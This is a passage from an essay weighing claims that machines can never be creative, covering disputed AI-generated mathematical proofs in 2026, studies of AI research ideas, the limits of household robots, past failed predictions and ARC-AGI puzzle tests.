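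The originality of those ideas is disputed. The rumours concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had found a breakdown in fluids without viscosity under an outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alpöge's collaborator suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It concedes that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

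OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check is therefore good evidence that the equations can break down, but it doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

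### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro mode, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. This weakens the objection that machines succeed only through huge numbers of attempts, though many of the model's attempts at the other problems evidently failed.

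If each group answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9 percent. But a group can contain several results, and OpenAI chose the problems, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 3 percent on Epoch's set. A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has asked AI companies to explain how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. A company can make its model look better by choosing problems that are open mainly because few people have tried them.

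Some of the October results were clearly not of that kind. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had made the progress on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. Other results were wrong, and Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers that month because of a sign error. They are a small share of the 722, but the rest need careful checking too.

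### Answers that experts didn't expect

One October manuscript continued the work Strassen began on matrix multiplication, where ω denotes the lowest possible exponent. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists the best results over the years. Researchers lowered the known upper bound on ω from about 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371339 in 2024, and a DeepMind optimiser lowered it to 2.371177 in August 2026. OpenAI's model then lowered it to 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large as DeepMind's.

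In November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better than 2.25. This is a different kind of achievement, because a search can find a good solution without showing that no better one exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives the example of a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found it in March 2003, and anyone could check its length, but proving it was the shortest took 14 more months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

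OpenAI's proof supposes that a faster multiplication method exists, then shows that such a method would make it possible to combine many circuits that check lists for repeated items into one impossibly small circuit. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch, a computer scientist, admits that he had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 was the limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω was 2.

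The proof isn't fully settled. A Russian report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), explains that the Lean version covers only methods without division, while the paper also allows division. According to Kasanmascheff, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, which would contradict OpenAI's result.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false, an even clearer case of a model's result contradicting the experts. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether any set of answers to yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every possibility for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, any method's worst-case running time must grow exponentially with n, and hundreds of papers had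 relied on this assumption.

OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to help verify and explain the proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared about a month later.

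If a model could only repeat the most common view in its training text, its answer should have been that the hypothesis was probably true. The different answer is strong evidence that predicting text doesn't confine a model to what people already believe. It doesn't refute every version of the remixing argument, since a proof can reach an unexpected conclusion by combining known techniques.

### Who had the ideas

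The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as possible. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, and admits that his own description of them "might make zero sense".

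Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day after its release. They used several independent checking programs, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis but not the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

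IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that nobody yet fully understands it. Kelly holds that something even the best mathematicians can't follow isn't a proof. Mathematicians may well come to understand this one, but the hypothesis is already about as certain as computer checking can make it.

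Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, so the machine did not work alone. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the claim that the human member of a team always supplies the creativity. So is a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. It gives a method that researchers had sought for decades, one that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI". They checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it. This reverses the popular picture in which people have the ideas and machines do the routine work.

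The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is the best example of a machine's proof that people have also understood. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. It is that if a formula turns many yes-or-no inputs into a number between 0 and 1, and that number varies enough, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved it in 2026 with an internal version of Claude. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that a researcher set the problem and checked the results, and that the system found a complete proof on the third day. The proof builds on earlier work by people, but its key step is a new inequality, which the system derived by pairing up inputs.

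Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that experts have gone through the AI's proof of the conjecture, and that four of them have written an explanation for other researchers. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years, which is a fair point in favour of human mathematicians, although the AI still proved it first.

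The companies' models also sometimes had similar ideas. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which look much alike, differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. Aaronson, who had only begun to study the proofs, thought their techniques looked similar. This might be another case of different models giving similar answers, but people also often make the same discovery independently, and some mathematical approaches are alike because few others work.

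### Science without a reliable verifier

Outside mathematics, it's often harder to establish what a machine has discovered. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, 2026).

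If the group is right, people had chosen the subject and recognised its importance long before Claude was involved, and they may also have supplied the central idea. Claude could still have contributed something they had missed. Experiments can show whether an enzyme works as claimed, but not who thought of it first. To settle that, outsiders would need dated laboratory records and everything people had told Claude. Without them, the discovery is weak evidence of machine creativity, even if the enzyme system is new and important.

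Research on AI itself seems better suited to machines because experiments run on computers and produce scores. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

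Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But they knew the questions better than anyone, so their opinion deserves a lot of weight. A program could confirm that the agents' code ran, but people had to decide whether the results answered the question in a worthwhile way. This is roughly the opposite of Khanna and colleagues' paper, in which the AI supplied the main ideas. The difference may come partly from the agents' older models and partly from the problem, since Khanna and colleagues knew exactly what a solution had to do.

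For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 experts in language technology to write research proposals and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the machine's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. They also rated the machine's ideas as slightly less feasible, but this difference was too small to be reliable.

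The system generated 4,000 short ideas for each research topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. A program filtered out the repeats. Choosing the good ideas was harder, because language models' rankings of proposals matched experts' judgements less closely than the experts' judgements matched one another.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper on the results. When reviewers judged these papers, the ratings of the machine's ideas fell further than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher.

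The second study shows that a proposal's ratings can be a poor guide to what it will achieve. Many of the machine's ideas sounded better than they were, and the reviewers couldn't tell until someone had done the work. The first reviewers may still have been right about novelty, because an idea can be new and still fail. The model dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

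### What verifiers leave to people

A system that usually fails can still be useful if a computer can check its answers quickly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's proofs is correct, and an expert needs a day to check each one. Finding a correct proof would take the expert nearly three years on average, while a computer might check all 1,000 in an afternoon. Developers can also use the check to reward correct answers during training, which gives the model more practice than any person could supervise.

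Results in Go and mathematics are easy to check, which helps explain why machines have done so well there. It also affects which successes people hear about. Anyone can confirm a computer-checked proof, but a promising idea in biology may take years to test. The lack of equally clear results in other sciences is therefore only weak evidence that machines have no good ideas in those fields.

Even in mathematics, a verifier such as Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. Somebody has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about, and Lean can't determine whether a theorem is important. In OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication, the proof relied on a second result about circuits that check whether a list contains repeated items. The model's proof implied that such circuits need at least n(log n)^a gates for a list of n items,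 where a is a positive constant. All previously known lower limits of this kind grew only in proportion to n.

OpenAI had not announced this as a discovery. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper, and that it's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). Nobody had fully verified it by early December. If it holds up, the model produced a major theorem and people recognised its value.

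This shows that a correct proof can go unnoticed until someone understands why it matters, but not that only humans can recognise value. Nobody is known to have asked the model which parts of its proof were most important, and a model that knows the literature might well have pointed to the circuit result.

People still have a bigger role in choosing the questions. Riemann, Valiant, Aaronson and Ambainis posed their problems long before a machine solved them, and mathematicians had already decided the problems were worth solving. New concepts are harder to assess. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that several of the November results share a new mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, grids of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. If mathematicians adopt that framework and use it to ask new questions, the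 machines will have done something closer to what Boden called transformational creativity. That could take years to judge, as it did with many human concepts.

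## What robots can and cannot do in the physical world

Robots with hands still struggle to make a bed, even though AI systems with no physical body proved famous conjectures in 2026. People who claim that robots will never exceed human intelligence can point to this large gap between robots and humans if they mean physical robots, but it is less clear that a lack of creativity explains it.

### Moravec's paradox

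In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, held up well for decades. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, but no robot at the time could have walked into a stranger's kitchen and put away the cutlery.

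Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that control both. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with effort. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, though it takes only 36 single-digit multiplications and some addition. They recognise a mug half hidden behind a teapot without noticing the work, though it takes far more computation.

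The AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought that people are least aware of what their minds do best. This lack of awareness was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write a robot's rules by hand. Nobody can explain exactly how they keep hold of a wet glass in the way that a chess player can explain a move. Robots that learn from examples avoid part of this problem because programmers don't have to state the rules.

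### From an instruction to a movement

Many of the most capable new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and puts out motor commands. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes one from the start-up Physical Intelligence. The model has about five billion adjustable numbers, most of them in a version of Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from text and images. The system therefore had some information about fridges before it controlled any motors. A smaller network produces the movements.

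The model generates a short sequence of commands, the robot carries out some of them, and the model takes in new images and generates more. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of

log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | recent observations, context).

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the commands a from time t to h steps later. The observations are camera images and joint positions, and the context includes the instruction. Training therefore makes the recorded movements likely in the situations where they occurred, much as training a language model makes the next token likely.

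Many of the recordings are demonstrations by people who steer a robot remotely. Others show robots working on their own, sometimes badly, or people doing chores. Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained naively on this mixture would average different strategies. If half the demonstrators move an arm to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average movement knocks it over. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, their mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. The model can then learn from failures too, and users can ask it for fast work of quality 5.

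Robots also learn from practice and in simulation. Physical Intelligence used rewards to improve an earlier model's success rate on real tasks. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the humanoid robot maker Figure trained a low-level movement controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Figure varied the simulations so that the controller would also work on real robots.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

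Figure published an unusually strict test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had a humanoid robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robot had learned these three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes how Figure scored a humanoid robot on household tasks. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the corners met to within about an inch. Figure gave no credit for partial success, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

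Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* says they have not been independently peer reviewed.

A robot can be good at each step of a chore and still fail at the whole chore. Suppose it puts away all 14 toys in a room 56 percent of the time, with the same chance of success for every toy. It would then succeed with each toy about 96 percent of the time, since 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. To clear the whole room 95 percent of the time, it would have to cut its failures from about 1 toy in 25 to about 1 in 270.

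Independent tests are scarcer. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark that other laboratories can reproduce, tested seven models in more than 800 attempts at tasks such as stacking a block and folding a towel. One model, ACT, succeeded 18 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 8 percent in unfamiliar ones. ACT is fairly small and lacks the broad pretraining of the newest systems, so its performance is weak evidence of what the best robots can do, but it shows how badly a robot can do when it only copies a few demonstrations.

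### Reliability, speed and human help

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, assessed robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It found that robots already do well where the surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads heavy boxes in warehouses, apparently faster than people, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99 percent reliable. But no robot had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture or made a simple pasta or salad from start to finish.

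Some of the results they collected, which mostly come from the developers, show how performance varies with the task:

| Task | Success rate | Time compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 1.7 times as long |
| Sorting packages for an hour | about 95% | 4 times as long |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | 5 times as long |
| Folding jeans | 75% | at least 10 times as long |

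One robot folded more than 850 napkins without help, probably because napkins are all much alike. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52 percent on a set of deliberately difficult challenges, which included unlocking a door with a key.

People often help robots in ways that a video doesn't show. A business that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models still has a remote team that steps in when necessary. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that buyers of NEO, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during harder chores.

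Companies have begun home trials anyway. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, though in a model apartment. Robot designer Mark Rolston told Fast Company, in *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, that a humanoid in a home in 2026 "won't get anything done". That looks too pessimistic after Figure's test, but most owners would lose patience with a robot that fails at 44 percent of its chores.

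### Table tennis against professionals

Robots do much better at some physical tasks that most adults find very hard. Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, first played competitive matches in April 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*, it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. A year later it was beating professionals regularly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results from February to April 2026:

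| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 0% | No |

Ace's opponents had never faced it before and each played only a few matches, so they might do better with practice. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, found the robot hard to read because it had no emotions to exploit. She guessed it could rank in the top ten among women and around fiftieth among men. The professionals could still put much more spin on the ball than Ace could.

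Ace learned to rally by trial and error in simulation. Its serves came from a program that searched for ones that its model predicted would be competitive and that differed from those it had already tried. These two criteria are close to the standard definition of creativity, although a serve new to the program might be familiar to any professional.

Ace's success suggests that Moravec's paradox needs amending. Fast, precise movement is no longer the main difficulty, at least if engineers can simulate the task accurately and the rules define success. Ace always plays on a table of the same size and never has to search a room for the ball. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) likewise names generalisation to new places and objects as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

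### Using objects for new purposes

A person without a broom might improvise by sweeping with a newspaper. *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (2026) describes improvisation in workers as producing solutions that nobody taught them. It rates a robot's improvisation by how well the robot responds to situations outside its training.

Robots have been able to improvise in simple ways for years. In *Improvisation through Physical Understanding* (2019), a robot had to move pieces of trash without a proper tool, so it grasped a water bottle and swept them aside. One part of its software proposed actions, and another predicted what the camera would show after each one. When the researchers removed the predictions and left the robot to imitate, it generally failed to make meaningful use of tools. The full system did not use the tool when it had only one object to push,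 because a tool would have slowed it down.

*Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) describes RoboTool, a system that uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. The researchers designed six tasks that required the robots to use objects as tools. RoboTool made use of the objects' shapes, sizes and materials, and sometimes made a tool from what was available. Its success rate was 0.1 lower on real robots than in simulation, mainly because the robots misperceived something or carried out the plan badly. One four-legged robot fell off a soft sofa. The plans were better than their execution, though the researchers had made sure that each task could be solved.

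A newer example is weaker evidence of improvisation than it first seems. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 learned to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance it had not encountered before but used for its normal purpose. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* reports that the robot succeeded 5 percent of the time in an early experiment and 95 percent after researchers spent half an hour improving the instructions. The robot could evidently already make the necessary movements, but people worked out how to combine them.

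These experiments compared robots with other robot software, not with people, and most adults would find the water bottle task trivial. The models that plan for robots do better when they only have to suggest ideas. In the experiment by Carolus and colleagues, even the chatbots of early 2024 suggested more original uses for objects, on average, than people did. Suggesting a use is easier than making it work, because a reader can discard any suggestion that would break the object, while a robot has to find out for itself whether the newspaper is stiff enough to sweep with.

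### What holds robots back

The best evidence points to a shortage of suitable experience. Figure's model, which succeeded 56 percent of the time, had first learned from Index, the company's huge collection of recordings of human behaviour. A second model that had the same design and the same training in the three chores, but had not learned from Index, succeeded about 9 percent of the time. Both models controlled the same kind of body, so the hardware can't explain the difference. Physical Intelligence found something similar with π0.5, which followed instructions 94 percent of the time in unfamiliar cases, but only 33 percent when its training left out recordings from robots in many other homes.

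Robots need far more experience to learn than people do. Леви reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. A five-year-old has been awake for less than half that long and can already tidy toys in a strange house. Moravec would probably have answered that the child also inherits the results of evolution. Either way, people have an advantage here, but it is in learning quickly rather than in having original ideas.

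Performance on physical tasks also depends on the body being used. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a two-armed industrial robot for which they had no recordings of folding. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it folded T-shirts successfully 80 percent of the time, matching experienced human operators who steered the same robot through the task for the first time. Those operators can presumably fold shirts easily by hand, so the awkward arms and controls must have held them back, and their creativity didn't make up for it. They might well have overtaken the model after an hour's practice.

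For household work, reliability is a larger obstacle than power or price. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, and that Figure's humanoid costs $130,000. But they think many people would pay around $20,000 for a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90 percent reliability. NEO already costs that much. Speed matters even less than power or price, because a robot can work while its owner is out.

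Most of the chores that robots fail at don't require a new idea. Everyone knows what a made bed looks like, and a robot that drops the corner of the duvet has a problem with gripping or perception. A defender of the claim could reply that coping with an unfamiliar home is itself a kind of creativity, and Zappulli's argument about seeing a gourd in a new way makes this reply attractive. It has some force on a building site, where conditions change constantly and workers often have to invent a solution. But cats also move confidently through unfamiliar rooms, and few people would call that creative. If "creativity" covers every successful response to a new situation, the claim is no longer about the ability people have in mind when they mention Shakespeare or the Beatles.

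The claim is right that people are well ahead of robots at everyday physical work, but creativity is mostly not the reason. Even Prescott, who directed a robotics centre, based his case for people on imagination and said little about manual skill, where their advantage was easier to demonstrate.

### Strong at mathematics, weak in the kitchen

A robot can run on software that is excellent at abstract work and still be clumsy. OpenAI's strongest models prove theorems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Rivière and Denain report that Figure connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots keep track of a task, and that in a dishwasher demonstration, Figure's robot handled glasses, bowls and plates but no forks or knives.

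Giving a robot a model that is better at mathematics would probably not help it pick up a fork, because a different network controls its fingers. Figure's *Helix* describes a slower model that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one that adjusts the motors 200 times a second. The faster model has five milliseconds for each adjustment, while a large model may work on a proof for hours.

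Mistakes also have worse consequences in a kitchen. A system that searches for proofs can discard a thousand failed attempts, but a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage. The robot can practice in simulation without breaking anything, as Ace did, but a bouncing ball is much easier to simulate than a crumpled duvet or a half-cooked egg.

This gap shows that machines don't surpass people at everything. But a robot's weak grip is poor evidence about its intelligence, since a mathematician who loses the use of her hands doesn't become less intelligent. Its failures of perception and judgement are better evidence, because most people consider noticing that a pan is about to boil over and knowing what to do about it to be part of intelligence.

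## What growing capability does to "never" and "always"

Robots that can't reliably make a bed in 2026 are behind people now, but that doesn't mean robots always will be. To justify "never", there must be a barrier that no future design could overcome, as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion.

Machines could trail people in creative work for centuries even if nothing prevents them from catching up, and fast progress can stop. No number of failures would refute "one day", so evidence about growing capability can't prove the defenders of "never" right, although a machine that did better creative work than people would prove them wrong. The evidence can show how well people have so far distinguished what machines can't do yet from what they can never do, and how quickly machines have closed some of the gaps.

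### Predictions about chess and music

Some early predictions were far too optimistic. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value. The chess prediction took about four decades to come true.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), reporting that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program. He argued that a strong player sees at once which part of the board matters and only then calculates, rather than counting through thousands of continuations. A computer could only count, and the number of continuations grows very fast. With typically about 35 legal moves per turn, looking five moves ahead for each side means considering about 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 3 quadrillion.

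Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, two years later. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Once a chess program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move, so Deep Blue didn't need to examine all 3 quadrillion sequences. With this shortcut, a program that always looked at the best moves first would examine only about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, of the 35¹⁰ sequences, which would take a machine as fast as Deep Blue about half a second. Real programs don't order moves perfectly, but they do it well enough for the shortcut to save a huge amount of work.

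Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that computers couldn't play good chess. That is mostly fair, though the title of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, suggests a broader claim. He was also right about how people play, but that didn't mean a machine had to play the same way.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

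Hofstadter thought that a program would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. To compose like Chopin or Bach, it would have to make its own way through the world and know joy and loneliness. In the 1980s, the composer David Cope began developing a program that took composers' scores apart and recombined the fragments. In the 1990s, Hofstadter presented one of its mazurkas at the Eastman School of Music alongside a real one by Chopin, and many of the trained musicians in the audience mistook the program's piece for Chopin's. The program had none of the experience Hofstadter had thought it would need. A defender can reply that it borrowed a style Chopin had to invent, but that is a different requirement from the one Hofstadter set.

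He stayed sceptical of language models for a long time. In 2022, he published absurd questions that had fooled GPT-3, including when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. A year later, he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to rival human intelligence, but he now feared they would soon surpass it. People with such a large stake in a view rarely give it up in public, though one man's change of mind isn't strong evidence about machines.

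Some sceptical predictions have survived. Dreyfus expected hand-written rules to fail at common sense, and the systems that now have some common sense learned it from data instead. Moravec observed that machines find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning, and this is still true of the work done in most kitchens. A list of failed predictions also makes sceptics look worse than they are, because a forecast of "never" can only be settled by being proved wrong.

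### Whether the definition keeps moving

After Deep Blue's victory, many people decided that chess hadn't required much intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this tendency by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If people remove each ability from the definition as soon as a machine acquires it, the claim that machines will never be intelligent is true no matter what machines can do, and no one can use it to predict what they will do.

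Defenders can fairly reply that Deep Blue showed excellent chess doesn't require general intelligence. People had naturally thought otherwise, because those who play excellent chess tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning. Giving up chess as a measure of general intelligence was therefore reasonable, like giving up a medical test that turns out to produce false positives. The random program that scores well on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) is a similar case.

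The reply works only if defenders treat machines' failures the same way as their successes. If winning at chess is weak evidence that a machine has general intelligence, then losing at chess in 1965 was equally weak evidence that machines lacked it. Defenders also have to apply the new standard to people, few of whom have ever founded a new style.

It also helps if defenders of the claim say in advance what would change their minds. The prediction "A computer will never beat the world champion" turned out to be false, but it was a good prediction because it made clear what would disprove it. "A computer will never be truly creative" doesn't do this unless its author names a result that would count as true creativity.

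### Larger models and divergent thinking

Developers have improved language models partly by making them larger, which means adding adjustable values, or parameters, to their networks. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models from ten families, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Each model took the DAT 700 times and wrote plot summaries for 250 real films. The researchers scored the summaries by how far apart in meaning their words were.

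Larger models scored higher on both tasks, but the gains shrank. Zhuo and colleagues fitted this curve to the DAT scores, adding an adjustment for each model family:

score = 66.80 + 11.37x − 2.87x².

Here x rises with the logarithm of the model's size. The published coefficients are consistent with each other if x is log₁₀(1 + size in billions of parameters). On that reading, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds about 5.6 points, and going to 100 billion adds another 2.5. The curve peaks at around 95 billion and then falls, so a trillion-parameter model scores about 3 points less than one with 100 billion.

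The fall may come from the equation, because a curve with a negative x² term eventually turns down. Zhuo and colleagues claim only diminishing returns, which still appeared when they changed the temperature or left out the OpenAI and Anthropic models. They had to estimate the sizes of those models because the companies don't publish them.

This is some of the best evidence for the claim, since it suggests that developers can't increase originality without limit by building bigger networks. But it isn't evidence that humans will always lead. The 26,585 people in the comparison averaged 80.86 on the DAT, while the one Kimi model, with about a trillion parameters, averaged about 83.5 according to the fitted equation. If models levelled off above the human average, they would still permanently outscore the average person, at least on this test.

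The DAT itself may also cause some of the levelling-off. Its scores have a practical upper limit because even unrelated words have some similarity, so a model that already does well has little room to improve. The film task uses real films, so a model that remembers a plot may report it, which is a sensible response to the request but not a creative one. Neither score measures whether people would think the answers are good.

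Size is also only one source of progress. Some of the largest models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their total size exaggerates the computation behind an answer. Developers have also improved models with better training and by letting them reason at length before they answer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on a series of puzzle tests, gives an extreme example. A network with only 7 million parameters reached 45 percent on the first test by repeatedly refining its answer. It was specialized and couldn't write a poem or book a flight, but it scored higher than far larger general models from a few years earlier.

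### Learning unfamiliar games

The puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. Chollet wanted a test that machines couldn't pass by remembering similar examples. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, was released in 2019. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. AI systems stayed below 20 percent for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. By November 2026, several models had scored 98.5 percent.

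In March 2026 the foundation released a harder kind of test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player enters a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything at random scores very low.

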